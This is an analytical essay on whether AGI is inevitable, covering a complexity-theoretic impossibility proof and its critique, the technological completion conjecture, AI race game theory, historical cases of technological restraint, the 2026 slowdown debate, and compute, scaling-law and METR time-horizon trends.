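They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

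Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If one behaviour in a thousand is human-like, guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method only has to find such a program with some probability, which has the same kind of minimum.

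A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. An intractable problem has no method of the first kind, so small cases may be solvable, but the cost soon becomes astronomical. (The result depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption, closely related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP.)

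The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a stream of yes-or-no examples, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. An earlier theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this problem is intractable. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. You could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and otherwise it does not. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

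To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the learning method must work on any examples the problem supplies, even if they have no connection with human behaviour. The whole proof depends on this requirement. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues accordingly require the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution" of the data, provided only that a computer could generate the examples efficiently.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof goes wrong at this point. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at have regularities that random dots lack. The theorem shows that no method can learn *every* pattern a computer can generate, including those produced by cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. Computer scientists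 already knew this. The theorem does not settle whether a method can learn the particular patterns in human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "telling dark images from bright ones". The mathematics does not refer to people, so the same proof would show that no machine can tractably learn this task either. The task is trivial, so something must be wrong with the inference from the theorem to the particular case.

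To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it is hard. One possible approach starts from the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, some of which may be impossible to learn from their results alone. Guerzhoy replies that data which included the intermediate steps might make the learning easy, and that leaving them out could make the problem artificial. Predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key is impossible to learn, but it isn't an example of human-like behaviour because people can't do it either.

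A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that learning cannot be general in an absolute sense because, by the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task. That is correct, but it applies to human learners as much as to machines. AGI has to match people at the tasks people do, and a method with a suitable bias could be good at those while failing at countless meaningless ones. Children presumably have such a bias, since they learn to speak from the behaviour of the people around them.

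Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing AI systems are "decoys" that fail even their low standard of beating random guessing. This is hard to believe of a chatbot that usually replies in relevant, grammatical English, since almost every random string of characters is gibberish. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so such examples can't refute it, but neither can it show that learning fails at the finite level of complexity people deal with.

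Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language through evolution. If no physical process could tractably do that, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that creating minds is intractable by any route. It has less force against the 2024 theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

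Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no proof of inevitability exists. Part of their case holds even though their own proof fails. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a feasible way to carry it out, and that knowing the object exists is not enough. They go too far in demanding a mathematical proof, since engineers are often rightly confident without one. But it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of feasibility, and the argument from the brain doesn't provide it.

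### What birds showed about flight

Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, so any argument that it was impossible had to be wrong. An argument that no physical system can be generally intelligent faces the same difficulty, because humans are generally intelligent. P(possible) should therefore be close to 1 for a machine that only has to match human performance, at any price and by any method.

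Birds were much less useful as a guide to how people could fly. People who strapped on wings and flapped could not stay up, because human muscles are too weak for the weight. The Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 with fixed wings and a petrol engine. Whether people would fly had little to do with whether anyone would build an artificial bird, though a critic who said nobody would build one would have been right for centuries.

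Showing that general machine intelligence is possible also does not show what it would cost. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that some physical system can be intelligent on little power, but not that a computer can. The brain argument alone therefore does not show that HLMI is possible, because HLMI must also cost less than human workers. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" in response to this kind of reasoning.

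It also doesn't show when such a machine might be built, or that anyone will try to build one. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds and designed flying machines in the late fifteenth century. He was right that people could fly, but he could not have learned from birds that it would take another four hundred years.

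## Whether what is possible gets built

Sam Harris and Vernor Vinge both went straight from the claim that people can build a superhuman machine to the claim that they will. Nick Bostrom states the principle behind that step more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he calls it the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

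### What the conjecture claims

The words "important basic" make the conjecture much easier to believe. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* leaves them out and extends the idea to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. But some possible machines are of no use to anyone. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads.

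Bostrom also distinguishes obtaining a capability from using it. The conjecture would still be true if people learned how to build AGI and then left it switched off.

He names two ways in which it could be false. A capability might be possible but too hard for people ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues. Bostrom thinks neglected technologies tend to arrive anyway, because progress elsewhere makes them easier until "even a tiny effort will succeed". The first human genome took an international project over a decade and cost billions of dollars, but a single laboratory can now sequence one in about a day. A government that wanted to prevent sequencing would now have to watch thousands of laboratories instead of stopping one project. If better chips and methods make AGI cheaper in the same way, a ban on it will become harder to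 enforce every decade.

Bostrom's condition covers science and technology as a whole. If every country banned AI research but carried on with physics, medicine and chip design, development would not have ceased, so the conjecture implies that people would obtain AGI anyway. The conjecture is therefore stronger than the inevitability premise, which assumes that researchers keep working on AGI itself. Someone who expects a nuclear war to end all research can still accept the conjecture, because its condition would not hold, but anyone who thinks a ban on AGI alone could last forever has to reject it.

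It also has no deadline. Suppose every government bans AGI, and the ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. It would then have about a 52% chance of collapsing by 2100 and a 99% chance of collapsing within 500 years. That near-certainty in the long run depends on the yearly chance staying near 1%. If the yearly chance shrank by a fiftieth each year because governments were getting better at enforcement, the ban would have only about a 39% chance of ever collapsing.

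In a shorter 2009 essay with the same title, Bostrom asks people who doubt such technologies whether they mean never, "Not even in fifty years? Two hundred years? Ten thousand years?" This is a good question for anyone who thinks AGI is merely difficult. It is a weaker challenge to anyone who thinks people might decide not to build AGI, though they would still have to explain how that decision could last ten thousand years.

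### Competition instead of choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and human choices do little to change its course. Few people accept the label, and critics mostly use it to dismiss claims they dislike. Bostrom says one can recognise how much technology shapes society without accepting "any strong form" of determinism, and he allows that the Industrial Revolution might never have happened.

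The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a moderate version. He argues that individuals and societies are free to refuse a technology, but they compete with others for wealth and military power. If the technology is useful enough in that competition, the groups that adopt it grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while those that refuse it shrink or give in. Over time the technology spreads, regardless of what most individuals wanted.

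The effect can be strong even when the advantage is small. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one adopts a technology and grows by 2% a year while the other refuses it and grows by 1%. Even if nobody in either country changes their mind about the technology, the adopter will account for 73% of their combined output after a century and 95% after three centuries.

Bostrom describes the same process in the shorter essay. In the past, when a country adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere, and its rivals eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. The exception he gives is a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the top. A singleton has no competitors, so it could stop a technology without penalty.

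Dafoe's version explains long stretches of history better than single decades, because selection takes time. It also applies only to technologies that benefit the group that adopts them. A weapon that reliably destroyed the country that built it would not spread through competition. Whether competition favours building AGI therefore depends on how dangerous AGI would be to its builders, who disagree about the danger.

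### The race as a game

Competition can also work much faster than selection, because people anticipate it. Grace presents the usual race argument as a two-player game. Each player owns property worth ten units, and building weapons costs one. If only one player builds weapons, that player takes everything the other owns. The table uses the same numbers for two AI developers, or two countries, that can each pause or continue. The first figure in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

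| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A continues | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (9 instead of 0) or continues (−1 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both continue and each loses a unit, although both would have preferred a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither player is greedy or mistaken, which helps explain why people who would like AI to slow down also find the argument convincing.

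But the table leaves out the danger of the technology. Grace adds it in another version, where if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything both own. A player who continues alone now expects −1, and if both continue, each expects −6. Pausing while the other continues still gives a player −10. Each player's best move is now to copy the other, so a joint pause is stable once both expect it.

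The same reasoning works for any probability of disaster, p. Continuing alone brings 9 − 20p, which beats the zero from a joint pause only if p is below 45%. If the other side continues anyway, continuing brings −1 − 10p, which beats the −10 from pausing alone if p is below 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each side should copy the other, and above 90%, neither should continue, whatever the other does.

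Grace points out that the payoffs are invented and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If disaster meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, the lower limit would drop from 45% to about 0.9%, while the upper limit would stay at 90%. She notes that the median machine learning researcher in her surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Anyone who accepts that estimate and thinks extinction is that much worse than losing the race is not in a prisoner's dilemma, but someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand still is.

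Even in the original table, players who meet repeatedly can keep a pause going by threatening to resume if the other side does. With these payoffs, the threat works if both sides think each round has at least a 90% chance of being followed by another. Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing. The threat fails if winning one round ends the game. Many people expect this of AGI, because a country with a large enough lead might never have to face its rivals again.

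Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one setting, AGI built without adequate safety work had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent was racing as fast as it could, yet the best strategy was still to work entirely on safety. She doesn't think her models are very good, but they do show that racing isn't always the best response to an opponent who is racing.

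### Technologies that people did without

People have passed up many valuable technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because it might harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, the project's researcher, has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Grace's list is longer and includes human cloning.

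Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, though no binding world treaty does. Grace finds this restraint notable, along with the similar restraint on editing human genes, because countries reached it without explicit coordination and despite a possible competitive advantage. She mentions one exception, a scientist in China who was imprisoned for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies. His punishment shows that the norm was strong even in a country that many people expect to ignore such norms. However, the norm did not prevent the births, and a norm against building AGI might fail after a single violation.

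The temptation to clone people is also weak, because a cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up and would earn its makers little or nothing. Cloning techniques already work on other primates, so people have arguably obtained most of the capability and declined to use it, which fits Bostrom's conjecture.

Nuclear power offers much larger rewards. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares countries with similar access to the technology. After the 1973 oil crisis, France decided to rely on nuclear power, and by 2023 it got 70% of its electricity that way. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and closed all four of its plants by 1990, and 94% of voters rejected new ones in 2011. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident that year. An analysis that AI Impacts cites found that closing half of Germany's plants added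 $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to $0.2 billion.

By 2023, American companies had completed almost no nuclear reactors begun after 1978, though the United States never decided to give up nuclear power. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts estimates that moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to cheaply built nuclear plants would save $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas would save little money, so the loss from not building the plants depends heavily on which fuel they would have replaced.

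AI Impacts concludes that "Technological development is not inevitable." For nuclear power, that is true of deployment in particular countries. Italian voters, for example, could keep reactors out of Italy. But engineers had built working reactors before any of these countries refused them, the knowledge of how to build them remained, and France, China and India went on building them.

Geoengineering is a better test, because people opposed even research on it. The main proposal is to cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere that reflect some sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists nevertheless blocked even small experiments. Opponents argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe, although showing that would have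 required experiments. According to the table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, scientists first proposed the idea in 1974 and the taboo on studying it lasted until 2006. The taboo ended when the editor of a major climate journal defied it, and within about two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small community can hold back a technology for decades, but one prestigious member may be able to end the restraint.

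People can also give up a technology after using it. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has done so since. Fuel costs, noise and the small number of wealthy customers had more to do with this than ethical concern. People still wanted speed, but few would pay enough for it. Concorde is a counterexample to the idea that machines only ever get faster and more capable.

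Neglect also causes delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and Grace writes that nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Penicillin still came into wide use in the 1940s, so the delay is evidence against a forecast that a valuable drug will appear promptly, but not against the completion conjecture.

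AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, so its collection can't show how often restraint succeeds. But technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook, so people who think of history as a list of inventions will underestimate how often restraint happens.

### How far AGI resembles them

The companies building AI can expect to keep much of the money it earns, which sets AGI apart from all the technologies that people have given up. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases of abandoned technologies show people resisting strong temptation, because the benefits of nuclear power and faster vaccines went largely to the public. A power company, for example, does not get paid for the lung disease that its customers avoid. But a company whose AI could do a worker's job for a fraction of the wage would keep a good part of the gain, and Microsoft's early investment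 of $10 billion in OpenAI suggests how much investors thought that could be worth.

The high cost of developing AI makes restraint easier, at least for now. Only a few companies and states can afford the vast data centres needed to train the largest models, and a few builders are easier to regulate than thousands. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). To stop progress by limiting computing power, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

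Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction. Large data centres are also easy to see, but AI Impacts points out that one training a new AI system may look just like one updating a search engine. Detectability can't be decisive by itself, because the norm against human cloning has held even though a cloned baby is harder to spot than a power station or a data centre. It matters more when people badly want to break the rule.

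The biggest difference with AGI is that a ban would fail completely the first time anyone built it. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so Italy's refusal of nuclear power reduced the total risk even though France went ahead. If ten countries or companies could build AGI and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only about 60%. Their decisions would not be independent, since each would watch the others, so the chance could be higher or lower.

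AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists, which favours restraint on AGI. Anti-nuclear campaigners opposed a technology that already had finished designs, trained engineers and obvious benefits, whereas nobody has finished designs for AGI in the demanding sense of HLMI. However, researchers have already built successful careers and made fortunes in AI, so establishing a taboo like the one on geoengineering would require changing the minds of people who have spent decades on the work.

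### The slowdown debate of 2026

People at the leading AI companies have begun to describe the race in much the same terms as the table. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

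John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It helps when each side wants to pause as long as the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by continuing even if it is sure the other will pause. Schulman's reason makes sense if he thinks the real situation is closer to Grace's second game.

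By September several chief executives were calling for a slowdown, which China described as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His position went against public opinion in a poll they cite, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

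At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Soon afterwards, he rejected calls for joint safety work with China, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development, but any later agreement would need channels like it.

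Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the top American companies usually stay within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months.

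The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have much less effect than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A compulsory wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and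 the second by three and a half to five months.

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and nobody can check them against what would have happened otherwise. If they are roughly right, the delay is weak evidence about the race. Anthropic paused alone, which no company should do according to the payoff table. But accepting the loss of a few days of progress doesn't show that a company would give up its lead. The delay shows most clearly that the schedule was a choice, which a strict technological determinist would have trouble explaining.

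### Obstacles to an agreement

The AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States leads China by around seven months, according to the figure Finke uses, so it could not slow down for that long and stay ahead. A long slowdown would therefore probably need an international agreement. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks such an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

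Finke imagines a treaty between China and NATO members that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Unless each side could physically shut down the other's chips, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Countries outside the treaty might catch up. Signatories would want the right to withdraw in case their view of the risk changed. Others might dispute a withdrawal, as the United Nations still disputes North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

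Countries would also have to agree on when to relax the limit. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending its restrictions. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might not trust it, and companies would spend heavily to meet whatever test it set. Finke recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A country that had to leave because of extraordinary events would give four months' notice.

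The nuclear precedent is more encouraging than it looks. Countries accepted international inspections of their nuclear facilities on an unprecedented scale, which Finke attributes to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Governments that took AI as seriously might accept similar inspections, but so far the American and Chinese governments have shown little sign of it.

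### A belief that can make itself true

In the games where each side should copy the other, the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other. If disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would lose a player 1,000 units, and Grace's other numbers stay the same, a player should continue only if the other side is more than 83% likely to continue. Two players who each think AGI is inevitable will put that probability near 100%, so both will continue and their prediction will come true. With the same risks and rewards, both will pause if each thinks the other is 70% likely to continue.

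The belief also affects people outside the companies. A senator who thinks that a pause is "not going to happen" has little reason to draft one, and a researcher who thinks that someone else will build AGI anyway has less reason to refuse to help. Dotson (2015) discusses work on the social processes that make people see some technologies as unavoidable, and treats that belief as a political problem for democracies. Grace describes a version of the belief she met among people who worry about AI. For years, they dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless while working on technical problems that looked just as hard.

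Companies can also create the competition they cite. If one company's racing leads its rivals to race, each of them can truthfully say that the others are not slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads its rivals to race too.

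This effect has limits. If the danger is small enough for the original table to apply, both sides continue regardless of what they believe about each other. Confidence that AGI is coming can also provoke resistance, and the people who signed the July statement expected it soon. And a belief that fulfils itself is still true. A depositor who expects a run on a bank and joins the queue may be right that the bank will fail, but would be wrong to think that it had to fail whatever the depositors did.

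### Delay and prevention

Grace notices a tendency to treat any temporary delay as worthless. A ten-year pause would not refute the premise that AGI is inevitable, but it could matter enormously to people alive today and to anyone trying to make AGI safe.

Most of the proposals made in 2026 are for delay. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it down. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a slowdown that lasts until researchers know with high confidence how to build such systems safely. Finke notes that most proposed treaties are meant to be temporary, though some people think governments should never permit certain levels of capability, which is the only one of these positions that amounts to prevention.

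A delay could still end up preventing AGI. During a long pause, governments might build the means to monitor data centres, people might get used to living without AGI, and companies pursuing it might lose their investors. Delay had that effect on reactor construction in the United States, though nobody decided to end it permanently. A pause could also make AGI easier to build, if chips and algorithms kept improving until a small group could build it in secret.

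The historical examples are too recent to help much in choosing between these outcomes. Italy has done without nuclear power since 1990, and the norm against cloning people has held for about three decades since Dolly. Preventing AGI permanently would require restraint that lasts far longer, against a stronger temptation, in every country able to build it. A treaty could not guarantee that either. Some treaties, such as the UN Charter, have no expiry date, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all agree.

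## What the trend argument extrapolates

The trend argument takes a measured trend in AI progress and extends it to the level that would amount to AGI. Forecasters use data on the resources that go into AI models, on how a model's errors shrink as those resources grow, and on how hard a task a model can complete. The data on resources are the cleanest and go back furthest, but only the data on tasks directly test what AI can do.

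### More chips and much more money

The training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. At fivefold a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

A quantity that starts at Q₀ and doubles every D months reaches Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. Taking logarithms gives

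log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q₀ + t/D

Steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1/D on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Anyone who extends the line assumes that the doubling time will stay the same.

Training compute grows because companies spend more on each model and because each dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The present trend therefore depends mostly on investors, unlike Kurzweil's curve, which tracked computation per dollar and so depended on engineers. Performance per dollar hasn't risen smoothly either. It barely moved until mid-2024,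 then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

Compute-based forecasts combine these growth rates with a guess at how much training compute AGI would take. Sarma and colleagues report that such models now put their central dates in the 2030s. If AGI takes a thousand times more compute than a forecaster guessed, companies need ten more doublings, which would take only 4.3 years at the present rate. An error in the growth rate can matter more. With a doubling time of nine months, the same increase would take seven and a half years. These forecasts also assume that some finite amount of training, with methods similar to today's, would be enough.

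### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. As training compute C grows, the loss L tends to follow a power law:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Researchers find the constants E, a and b by fitting the formula to trained models. E is the error that no amount of computation removes, because people's writing is not fully predictable. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − b × log C, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A company can fit this line to small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

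The returns diminish steeply, so steady improvement needs exponentially growing inputs. With an illustrative b of 0.1, ten times the computation would leave 79% of the removable error. Halving that error would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the computation, which is just over four years of growth at the present rate. Halving it again would take another factor of 1,024.

Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because the laws have held up so regularly. But the laws predict a model's loss, and forecasters can't use the formula to work out whether a model with a given loss can repair a program or plan an experiment without testing it.

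The formula also assumes fixed methods, because a better method would have different values of a and b. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, so much of the difference presumably came from the new methods. A forecast based only on compute in early 2024 would therefore have been too low.

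### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of ability that forecasters extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called the benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates each number.

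1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI model with suitable tools attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
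4. The 50% horizon is h, because p(h) = 1/2. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/k).

A three-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

In the 2025 paper, the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Even so, METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

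The newest results come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks longer than any in the earlier set. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of the update. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a doubling every seven months.

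METR fits an exponential curve because that matched the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It doesn't fit an S-curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR therefore has a good reason not to publish an estimate, but this isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

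*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates METR's figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, enough to move a forecast by five to eight months without changing the slope of the trend line.

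Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. For AI models, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. At the measured growth rates, the leading models passed through this easier range sometime between 2022 and 2024, so some of the apparent progress in those years may have come from the choice of unit. The same finding makes the latest progress more impressive, because the horizon has kept growing at least as fast even though each doubling is now harder.

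### From three hours to a working day

We can use the doubling formula from the first section to project when models would reach a given horizon. Anthropic's Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching 8 hours takes log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) = 1.37 doublings. That would take about 5.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 9.6 months if it doubles every seven.

| 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
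|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.37 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.69 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.33 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The November results allow a rough check of the trend. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for tasks that take a working week, but METR's headline figures are usually for 50%. In the spring of 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, a ratio of eight. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The formula gives 4.6 to 6.2 hours for September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. So the trend was holding, and the model was probably still short of a full working day at 80%, but the check is far too coarse to show which of the two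 doubling times is right.

Most forecasters expected much slower growth. In the spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would have meant doubling about every 21 months. Even the superforecasters' date implied a doubling time of nearly eleven months. These forecasters either expected growth to slow soon or weren't extrapolating the trend at all.

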